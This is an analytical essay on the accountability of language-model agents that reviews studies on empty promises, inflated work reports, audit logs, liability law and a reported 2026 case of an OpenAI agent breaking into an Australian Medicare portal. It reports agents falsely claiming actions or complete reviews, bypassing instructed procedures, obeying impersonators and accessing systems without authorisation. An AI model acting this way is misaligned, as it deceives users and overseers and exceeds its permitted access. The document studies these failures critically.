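A language-model agent acts through tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to create a reminder, and the surrounding software executes it. Whether the agent can do anything tomorrow therefore depends on how someone has set it up. Tang and colleagues treat the agent as the debtor and the user as the creditor, and distinguish three ways in which a promise can be empty:

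- a capability failure, where the agent has no means of doing the thing at all ("I'll email you the summary", from an agent without email);
- a temporal failure, where the agent will not be running at the promised time and cannot schedule anything ("I'll remind you tomorrow");
- an agentive failure, where somebody else would have to act and the agent has no way to pass the task on ("A colleague will call you back").

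An agent may have the right tool and still not use it. Tang and colleagues call a promise "anchored" if the agent calls a suitable tool before it hands the conversation back to the user. If an agent with a reminder tool says "I'll remind you at 9 am" but never creates the reminder, it has made a promise it could have kept but left unanchored. The agent makes a false action claim, rather than a promise, if it says "Reminder set" when it has set no reminder.

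To measure how often this happens, Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests to four open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For example, a user might ask the agent to report when a software build had finished, or to remember an allergy for next time. Each model ran in five setups. The basic setup described the model's tools but didn't state whether the model would run again later. Tang and colleagues say companies normally configure such agents this way.

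| Setup | Failure rate, four open-weight models |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass tasks to human staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% claimed an action that never took place. The best of the four models failed in 35.5% of its replies and the worst in 59.7%. In 41.2% of cases the models correctly told the user that they could not do what she wanted, so they could give the right answer but did not do so reliably.

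These rates depend heavily on the choice of requests. Tang and colleagues searched public chat logs for real examples but found almost none, so they wrote slightly over half of the set themselves. Without tools, the models failed on 51.7% of the requests the researchers wrote, but on only 26.2% of those taken from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of those from customer support. The 45.9% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general make empty promises. It does show that small models are unreliable when asked to act later, and people will probably make such requests more often as assistants take on more errands.

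Tang and colleagues also tested a frontier model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It failed in only 4.4% of its replies without tools and never falsely claimed to have acted in 5,860 replies. Mostly it told the user that it couldn't help or explained how to do the task herself. But GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge that labelled every reply in the study, including its own. Human annotators checked a sample of the labels, but only for the open-weight models. In that sample, the automatic judge caught 92% of the failures that the humans found, and about three in ten of the replies it flagged were not failures. Even after removing these false alarms, the open-weight models fail at least 31.5% of the time without tools. Leniency towards its own replies would not easily explain so large a gap, but the 4.4% figure deserves less trust because humans did not check the labels behind it.

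The paper concludes that promises without the necessary tool call "remain in every model", which seems too strong. With a scheduler available, one open-weight model, Gemma 4, made 0% of its promises without the necessary call. The figure for the frontier model was 1.2%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The frontier model often asked a question first, such as what time the user wanted the reminder, which is usually the right thing to do.

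The study compares three fixes. The first adds a short paragraph of facts to the model's instructions, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. The second, a "capability card", adds rules: never promise a later action without scheduling it, and say plainly when no tool can do the job. In the third, the checker examines each finished reply, and the model rewrites any that fail. Each fix can also make a model refuse requests it could have fulfilled. The table gives changes in percentage points.

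| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts takes no extra work, but it helps only where the agent can't act anyway. Checking and rewriting replies gives the best results, but the same checker flags the replies and scores the new versions, so part of the gain may just be wording that satisfies the checker. Rewriting also leaves the tool calls unchanged. The user learns that she has no reminder and can set an alarm on her phone, which is much better than falsely believing she has one, but the agent still hasn't used the scheduler available to it.

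### Promises an agent could have kept

Agents also break promises they could have kept. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied instructions about how to do a task. For example, an auditor may ask an assistant to open fifty files one at a time, and the assistant agrees but then reads them all with a single batch call. Under the default wording, six models, all now superseded, complied in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure ten times out of ten and bypassed it every time.

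It is unclear how many of these sessions contain a broken instruction, because the default wording, which Shin summarises as "check these files", does not by itself rule out a batch call. When the wording included "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, but Llama 3.3 complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did. A single mid-session correction also fixed the behaviour in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it. Much of the problem seems to be default behaviour that a clearer instruction can change.

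The privacy task is better evidence because the models had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. They had to scan a file for personal data, mask that data and only then analyse the file, and they followed this procedure in 4% of sessions. When instructed to record a reason for each decision, they complied in 97%. Shin's explanation is that training rewards text that people like to read, and written reasons improve the text while masking does not. This is plausible. Shin also claims to prove that such training makes a gap between words and conduct inevitable, but the proof shows only that, of two models whose text earns the same top reward, one may serve the user better. It doesn't show that training will produce the worse one.

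Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested promises to other players in six simple games. In the public goods game, each player has five tokens and may put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. Suppose three players each announce that they will contribute everything. If they all do, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one secretly contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each.

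Nine models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with rates ranging from 29.4% for one of the Qwen models to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these departures were harmless. For example, if two players announce that they will volunteer for a task that needs only one, one of them can drop out without leaving anyone worse off. The models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming anyone, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense.

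But the models had not made the promises themselves. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and told each model what it had "publicly announced" and that its goal was to maximise its payout. In Singh's terms, somebody other than the debtor created the commitment. Shi and colleagues reply that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. I doubt this holds in general, since people feel less bound by promises that others made for them, and models might also treat the two differently.

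The experiment still matters for accountability because a company might give its trading agent the same instruction to maximise a payoff. It suggests that such an agent will give little weight to its earlier announcements unless its principal tells it to keep them. It does not show how often agents break promises they made themselves.

One response is to give the agent less opportunity to break its word. In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), two agents in the game Minecraft divide up a job, such as crafting a table from planks. Each proposes what it will do and what its partner should do next, and they are committed only once a program confirms that the proposals are compatible. Other software then carries out the steps and checks the agents' inventories to confirm that the planks changed hands. *GenCoord* also records whether the agents fulfilled the commitment separately from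 whether they did the right job, since they can faithfully carry out a bad plan. These checks make breaches easy to detect. However, because software does most of the acting after the agreement, the study provides little evidence about whether models honour promises when they have a reason not to.

### Reports of finished work

After an agent finishes a task, the user usually has only the agent's own report of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of a session: the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software logs the calls as they happen, so an investigator can check the plan and the report against the log.

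Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran such a check on twelve recent models. The agents had to review a set of files, for instance to find security problems in a billing service or to check a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once, nobody had sabotaged the tools, and each agent had instructions to report how it had scoped its review. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

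Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed to have reviewed everything in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in the remaining fifth.

The models failed in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files out, it always either admitted this or falsely claimed a complete review. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it did not mention the missing files in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs. Counting both false claims and unmentioned omissions, Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 59% of its incomplete runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 96%.

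An agent that falsely claims to have read every file breaks what Chopra and Singh call a dialectical commitment. The claim can also hide missed defects from the user. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. These agents missed more because they had read less, and the user couldn't tell this from the report.

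The evidence is limited to five file-review tasks, where an agent can easily skip part of the work and a summary hides the omission. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each report was misleading, although software determined which files the agent had covered. Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no claim about intent. An agent may have lost track of what it read, but the user is misled whether or not the agent intended it.

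As evidence from ordinary use, they cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This figure doesn't show how often inaccurate self-reports occur per session. They also quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents, the helpers it delegates work to, without verifying them. This is a problem for any arrangement like Baldoni and colleagues' yoghurt factory, where a supervising agent builds its account from what the other agents tell it.

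### Whom does the agent answer to?

An agent can also report truthfully to the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a shared chat server, and an owner who had configured it and could change its permissions. Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. For any given agent, most of these researchers were non-owners.

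Some agents complied with non-owners who had no authority over them, and some disclosed sensitive information. Impersonating an owner also gave people access, because an agent that identifies people by the name on a chat message cannot tell who sent it. One agent, faced with a conflict over confidentiality and no tool for deleting emails, disabled its email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Several agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

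Shapira and colleagues also describe attacks that failed, including a request to help forge emails, which the agent refused. They wanted to find out what can go wrong, which takes only one example, so their eleven case studies give no failure rates. The software's scheduled tasks also frequently failed to start, so a promise can be anchored in the sense of *Empty Commitments* and still not be kept.

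Whether someone owns an agent determines whether it should follow their instructions, but not whether it owes them an explanation. A loan applicant does not own the bank's program, so she should not be able to tell it to approve her loan. A program that obeyed her would be dangerously easy to exploit. But she may still be entitled to ask why it refused her. If designers prevent such exploitation by teaching agents to ignore everyone except their owners, the agents will become safer but less accountable. An agent needs to keep track of whose instructions it should follow and to whom it owes an explanation, and to verify who is speaking before it acts on either.

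### When is an explanation an account?

A log can show that an agent did not open a file, but a loan applicant who asks why a program refused her wants the reason for the decision. If the program answers that her debts are too high for her income, that is an account of the refusal only if her debts really made the difference and someone other than the program can check that they did. A language model can write a sensible paragraph about her debts whether or not they affected the decision.

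Researchers have found that the step-by-step reasoning models write out before they answer can omit what drove the answer (Turpin and others, 2023, and Chen and others, 2025, both cited by Smyth and colleagues). Such reasoning can mislead the reader even when every sentence in it is true.

We can test the program's explanation by changing one thing at a time. If it still refuses the applicant after we halve her debts, but approves her when we change her postcode, its explanation was wrong. The test requires the original application and the same version of the model, and it must be run several times because a model's answers can vary. Shin points out that companies change, without notice, the models they offer over the internet. A bank that relies on such a model may therefore be unable to repeat its decision a year later.

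Shi and colleagues examined what models write when they break a promise. They collected 20,428 cases in which a model did not do what it had announced, and used another model, GPT-5.1, to rate the reasoning from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning about breaking it). For most models, the majority of cases scored near the bottom of the scale. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly pursue the payoff without reflection and seldom set out to deceive.

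The scores alone can't establish this. The instructions called for only brief reasoning, so a model might have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning doesn't capture everything. A better test would be to remove the announcement from the prompt and check whether the model chooses differently. Still, it seems clear that an investigator who searches an agent's reasoning for an admission that it broke its word will usually not find one.

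Readers also struggle to tell from an agent's answers whether it followed its instructions. Shin gave nine people the text from 29 pairs of sessions, without the logs, and asked them to judge whether the model had done so. Fifteen of the items came from sessions where it had, and the majority did not recognise any of them. Language models were somewhat better judges, averaging between 40% and 53%, where random guessing would give about 33%. Shin infers that no human or machine could ever reliably tell from the text whether a model had complied. That is too strong as a general claim, because text sometimes does reveal what happened. An agent in the file-review study, for example, admitted that it had skipped files. When an agent doesn't admit such a failure, the log is much better evidence than its answers.

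### Does accountability require a trustworthy record?

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record must contain before anyone can judge an agent by it. In their example, an agent at a company reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. An auditor would need five things, which they call dimensions of auditability:

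- action recoverability: the record contains the agent's actions in enough detail to reconstruct them, so it includes what a database query asked for and returned;
- lifecycle coverage: it includes retries, blocked attempts and approvals, so the auditor can tell whether the agent rewrote an email that a safeguard had stopped;
- policy checkability: it contains whatever is necessary to decide if the agent broke a given rule;
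- responsibility attribution: it connects the action to everyone and everything involved, from the user through any other agents to the tool that sent the email;
- evidence integrity: nobody can alter it without leaving a sign.

An auditor can check whether an agent followed a policy only if the designers chose to record the relevant information. If a rule says that a human must approve every email to a customer, and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke the rule, even with millions of entries. Nian and colleagues state this as a formal proposition and rightly say that it is not deep, but it is a useful warning because nobody can add the missing field afterwards.

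They also claim that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility, and auditability as supplying enough trustworthy evidence to do so.

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the claim is broader, and it is too strong. The late supplier owes the buyer 240 euros whatever its agent's log contains, because the carrier's report is enough to establish the breach. The Athenian assembly also held officials to account without a signed log of what they had done.

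Nian and colleagues' own experiments are also evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. One of their methods hides statistical signals in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor can work out from a final text which agent wrote which part. In controlled tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent without conventional logs. They say that partial accountability is still possible when logs fail.

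The less we can rely on an agent's testimony, the more accountability depends on records that the agent did not write. A human official who lies to an inquiry risks her career and perhaps prosecution, so the inquiry has some reason to believe her. The agents in the file-review study risked nothing, and four out of five incomplete reviews misled the user. For agents like these, an inquiry into what happened and who was at fault can hardly start without a trustworthy log. A remedy that depends only on the breach, like the supplier's refund, does not need one.

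Such logs add little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a program that examines every tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It did less well on responsibility, because it recorded which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it. All the tools in their evidence are ones they built themselves, and nobody has yet used the five dimensions to audit a complete system. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than speed, because a full record of what an agent read will contain a lot of personal data about people with no part in the dispute.

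A record that meets all five conditions would preserve the data that the bank's program had and the steps it took. Someone could then run the postcode test, which would still be needed to find out why the program refused the applicant. A good record also doesn't give her any right to see it. The bank could keep a complete and properly signed log and open it only to its own auditors, and she would then need a regulator or a court to obtain it for her.

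## Who answers when an artificial agent breaks an obligation?

Suppose a court orders the bank to open its log, which shows that the lending program refused the applicant because of her postcode. The bank never instructed the program to use postcodes. The company that trained the underlying language model did not know that anyone would use it for loans. The program selected the postcode as a criterion, but it has no money to compensate her, and a verdict cannot harm it.

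### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that machines that learn produce outcomes for which nobody is responsible. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible if it does not work as specified, and the operator is responsible for how he uses one that does. Matthias thought both judgments rest on control, because we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if he can predict and influence it. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so its programmer did not write the rules it ends up following and its operator cannot foresee them. Matthias did not think society could realistically give up such machines, so he concluded that we would have to face the gap.

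Most language-model agents do not fit his description exactly, because the developer fixes the model before releasing it. But nobody wrote the rules such a model uses to choose between options either, and the argument applies whenever nobody could predict or control the choice.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, goes further and argues that it would be wrong to use weapons controlled by artificial agents. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by such an agent, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender, and he argues that no one could be responsible for their deaths. The programmers are not to blame if they warned that it might attack the wrong targets, or if its choices went beyond anything they could predict. The officer who sent it did not choose the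 target. Sparrow also rules out the machine, since he does not see how anyone could punish it.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison also helps his critics, because few people would excuse an officer who armed children and sent them into a village, whatever the children then decided to do.

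Porter generalises this point in a common reply to the gap, arguing that responsibility traces back to whoever chose to delegate. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink before driving. The bank likewise chose to give lending decisions to a program it could not predict, and it gave the program access to postcodes.

This reply closes only part of the gap. It works well for reckless delegation, but less well if the bank tested the program thoroughly, restricted its data and still ended up with one bad refusal in a million. We can trace that refusal to a decision to delegate, but the decision was reasonable, so there is little to blame anyone for.

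### Blame and the duty to answer

Who is to blame and who must answer are different questions. Blame depends on what someone knew, intended and could control, but a contract, statute or office can settle in advance who has to answer. A minister who took office last week may have to explain to parliament what her department did last year, though nobody blames her for it.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) similarly separates culpability from accountability. One of its gaps concerns culpability, and two concern accountability, where people cannot get an explanation from those who should give one. Matthias and Sparrow give reasons to expect the culpability gap, but their arguments do not show that nobody can have a duty to answer, because a legislator can assign that duty to the bank.

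Assigning the duty to answer does not guarantee a good answer, however. If the bank can tell the applicant only that the model recommended a refusal, she has someone to question but still doesn't have an explanation of why she was refused.

### How the law binds the principal

Contract law decides who must answer with little regard to blame. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, the model law that Kadaboina cites. Under section 14, two companies' programs can form a contract even if no one knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person who freely does something, such as clicking a button, that she has reason to know will complete the deal. According to the official comments, a program is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn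 from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

The Act gives people more protection from their own mistakes than it gives companies from mistakes by their programs. If someone mistypes an order and the seller's program gives her no chance to correct it, section 10 lets her cancel, provided she acts promptly and does not keep the benefit. A seller whose program quotes the wrong price has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

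In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's advice before a British Columbia small-claims tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied afterwards, and the airline refused the application.

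Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", called the argument remarkable and rejected it. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and owed Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

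The ruling is narrow. It does not bind other courts, and it rests on negligence, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. An airline with evidence of careful testing would have a better defence.

Later rulings have also made companies answer for their software. In 2025, the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false statement about a campaign group's funding, and it treated the statement as the company's own. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that screening software Workday supplies to employers rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers'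 agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to it. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. If the theory holds, a company that supplies a program may have to answer alongside the company that uses it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable, even without fault, for harm caused by a defect. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so courts will not apply the new rules to an artificial agent for some time.

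The directive addresses the gap in two ways. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release, so a manufacturer cannot simply use that ability as an excuse. A claimant who presents a plausible case can also ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

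The loan applicant would benefit from this kind of access to the bank's log, but the directive does not cover her claim. It covers death, injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that has no professional use. It excludes discrimination and purely financial loss. The sensor buyer could not use it either, because companies cannot claim under it. Both would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

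### Where agency law fits badly

All these rules treat the artificial agent as a tool, a product or part of a website. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as employees and estate agents, might seem a more natural model. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing AI agents, including five legal analyses. In one of these, Lior proposes an analogy with *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

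Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), another of the five, uses agency law mainly to diagnose problems. Strictly, American agency law does not apply to software, because its standard restatement allows only persons to be agents. But the familiar problems of delegation still arise: an agent knows things its principal does not, has discretion that nobody can spell out completely, and may not be loyal.

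Principals manage human agents by offering rewards, monitoring them, and dismissing or suing those who misbehave. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents. A bonus gives a program nothing it needs. A manager cannot supervise thousands of decisions a minute, especially if she cannot interpret the reasons for them. Suing the agent would be pointless because it owns nothing. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure that makes agents' activities visible, allocates liability for them, and takes account of people other than the agents' users.

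O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, are more worried about agents that are too loyal. A human employee whose boss tells her to destroy evidence has reason to refuse, partly because she could go to prison herself. Agents built only to obey, which they call "AI henchmen", would destroy it. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, treating them as legal actors but not legal persons, so that they wouldn't gain rights. Developers would design agents to refuse to break important laws, and the state could restrict the use of agents not designed this way, above all in government.

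The proposal would help accountability because a court or regulator could ask whether the agent itself had broken the law without first finding a person who intended the act. But the agent could not compensate anyone. A person or company would still have to do that, so the proposal adds a standard for judging agents without replacing their principals' liability.

### A chain of delegation

Suppose Marta, who owns a café, asks an AI assistant that company A runs to buy 40 chairs for at most €2,000. The assistant is an orchestrating agent, which means it divides a job into parts and gives them to other agents. It passes the purchase to a sub-agent that company B runs, and the sub-agent orders chairs from a shop for €2,600.

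The shop knew nothing about Marta's limit. If the law treats both agents as her tools, the shop can probably hold her to the order. She would then look to company A for a remedy, and A's own remedy would depend on where the limit got lost.

| Question | A's agent left out the limit | A's agent passed on the limit, but B's agent ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the shop the price? | Marta | Marta |
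| To whom does Marta complain about the extra €600? | A | A |
| Does A have a complaint against B? | No | Yes |
| Who has the records that explain the mistake? | A | B |

Marta complains to A in both cases because A is the only company she dealt with. Similarly, in Tan and Thoen's example, a seller still owes delivery after hiring a transport company. Under agency law, a human agent who appoints a subagent is also responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

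In the second case, A has to answer to Marta, but only B can explain why its agent ignored the limit. A therefore needs an agreement that entitles it to an account from B, like those in Baldoni and colleagues' yoghurt factory. Both companies should keep the message in which A's agent placed the order, since it shows which of the two cases applies.

Marta's position may be worse in practice. The chain of contracts gives her somebody to complain to, but A's terms of service might limit its liability to a month's subscription or make her responsible for every purchase. If A and B both use a model from the same developer, the mistake may come from the model, and that developer has no contract with Marta.

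### Causing a harm and answering for it

Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, propose a more exact way to describe such cases. A structural causal model has three parts,

M = (U, V, F)

where U contains the variables that we take as given, V contains those that the model explains, and F contains a function for each variable in V that determines its value from the other variables. We can draw the model as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

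In one of their examples, a military commander consults meteorologists and orders a pilot to launch a drone, which then crashes in bad weather. In a simplified version, W = 1 means that the weather is bad, O = 1 that the commander gives the order, T = 1 that the pilot launches the drone, and C = 1 that it crashes. We take W and O as given, and the functions are

T = O
C = T ∧ W

With W = 1 and O = 1, we get T = 1 and C = 1. To find out whether the pilot's action made a difference, we cut the arrow from O to T, set T to 0 and leave the weather as it was. Then C = 0 ∧ 1 = 0, so there is no crash. We also get C = 0 if we set either O or W to 0 instead. The pilot, the commander and the weather are all causes of the crash, and we can't tell from the equations which of them should explain it.

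Information about who is accountable has to come from a responsibility chart like the ones project managers use. Here, the chart makes the pilot responsible for the flight, but only the commander is accountable for it. If the armed forces changed their rules so that pilots had to answer for every take-off, the equations would stay the same even though a different person would be accountable.

The two can also come apart when someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose a second pilot stands ready to launch the drone if the first refuses. If T₁ and T₂ stand for a launch by each pilot, the functions become

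T₁ = O
T₂ = O ∧ ¬T₁
C = W ∧ (T₁ ∨ T₂)

If we set T₁ to 0, T₂ becomes 1 and the drone crashes anyway. On the simple test, the first pilot made no difference, although he launched the drone that crashed. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation, which Kacianka and colleagues use, avoids this problem by letting us hold T₂ at its actual value of 0 while we change T₁. The drone then doesn't crash, so the first pilot did cause the crash, and the commander was accountable throughout.

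Kacianka and colleagues maintain that an agent can be accountable only for effects that it caused. This is plausible for blame, but if accountability means having to answer, a new minister is a counterexample, because ministers have to answer for what their departments did before they took office.

Kacianka and colleagues also apply their method to the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber's developers had disabled the car's collision avoidance because it interfered with the computer control, and the safety driver did not notice the pedestrian. One path in their graph leads from the driver to the accident, and another leads from the developers through the disabled collision avoidance. Without more data, we cannot tell how much each path contributed. Since Uber hired the driver and is upstream of both paths, they find that it is unambiguously the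 accountable party.

Uber is a sensible choice because it had authority over the whole operation. Its position at the top of the graph does not justify the choice, because that position depends on where we chose to begin the graph. If we added the state of Arizona, which allowed the tests, Uber would no longer be at the top. Prosecutors, however, decided not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking at her phone according to federal investigators, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

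Causal models can also help designers decide what a system should log. In another example, a hobby pilot without permission to fly in bad weather launches a drone, which crashes. Kacianka and colleagues use the back-door criterion, a test of whether some other factor could distort our estimate of the pilot's effect on the crash. They conclude that the log needs only the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash. It can omit the weather only because their graph has no arrow from the weather to the crash. That assumption is strange, since bad weather can make a drone crash.

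The log would also omit the permission. An investigator could show that the pilot caused the crash, but not that he broke a rule by flying. Nian and colleagues offer a better guide here, requiring a log to contain whatever is needed to check a policy.

The causal approach is more useful when an outsider may have interfered. If an attacker could influence both the pilot and the drone, the operator can install an intrusion detection system and use its records to separate the attacker's effect from the pilot's. Alternatively, engineers can design the system so that the pilot affects the drone only through a remote control that the attacker cannot reach. Investigators can then estimate the pilot's effect without observing the attacker.

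### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal of Australia's national health insurance system. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate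 from the systems with individual claims.

The information phase, one of the three phases of accountability, began very late. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, they emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

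Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The government could not demand an account of something it did not know about, so OpenAI controlled when the process started. This is a serious weakness. The government needed either its own way to detect the intrusion or a rule requiring OpenAI to report it promptly, because better logs at OpenAI would not have fixed the problem.

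The debating phase began in private. Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI on 16 September, and Services Australia searched its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported. The debate became public on 6 October, when Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney and apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman declined to appear. A separate Senate inquiry had also asked Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to appear, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

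Kwon had two things to answer for. The agent had entered a system without authorisation, and the company had then taken a month after documenting the intrusion to tell anyone. Someone might invoke the responsibility gap for the intrusion if nobody at OpenAI could have predicted it. But the delay was an ordinary human decision, and much of Kwon's apology concerned it.

The judgment phase has so far produced no penalty. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation is therefore not a finding that no crime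 occurred. Some specialists wanted a prosecution, according to the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

A prosecutor would have difficulty proving the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, because it requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. The agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI maintains that the breach was unintentional.

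An Australian government review recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence as a way around this, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November but has not published the full report. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The proposal would put the tracing reply into criminal law, because the company's guilt would depend on what it did before the agent acted. A company that had taken reasonable steps would not be guilty, so the offence would not cover cases in which tracing finds nobody to blame.

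The proposed offence targets developers. That suits the Medicare case, where OpenAI both developed the agent and ran it. In a chain like Marta's, the company that developed the model may be less at fault than the one that gave it a task and a password without setting any limits.

The remedies have mostly been guarantees of non-repetition. OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately, monitor new models more closely during training, and check its agents' tests back to November 2025. The government plans a regulator with the power to impose financial penalties, and mandatory standards that require companies to report incidents quickly. Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. This concession is sensible when the company may be the only party that knows about a breach, provided it does not excuse the breach itself.

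Australian officials also had to account for their own conduct. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the responsible minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and texts. Kacianka and colleagues mention "felt accountability", a psychologists' term for the expectation that someone may evaluate what one does, and the messages contain a clear example. On 19 September, someone in the minister's office suggested briefing the country's AI Safety Institute that Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

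## Can an artificial agent be accountable in its own right?

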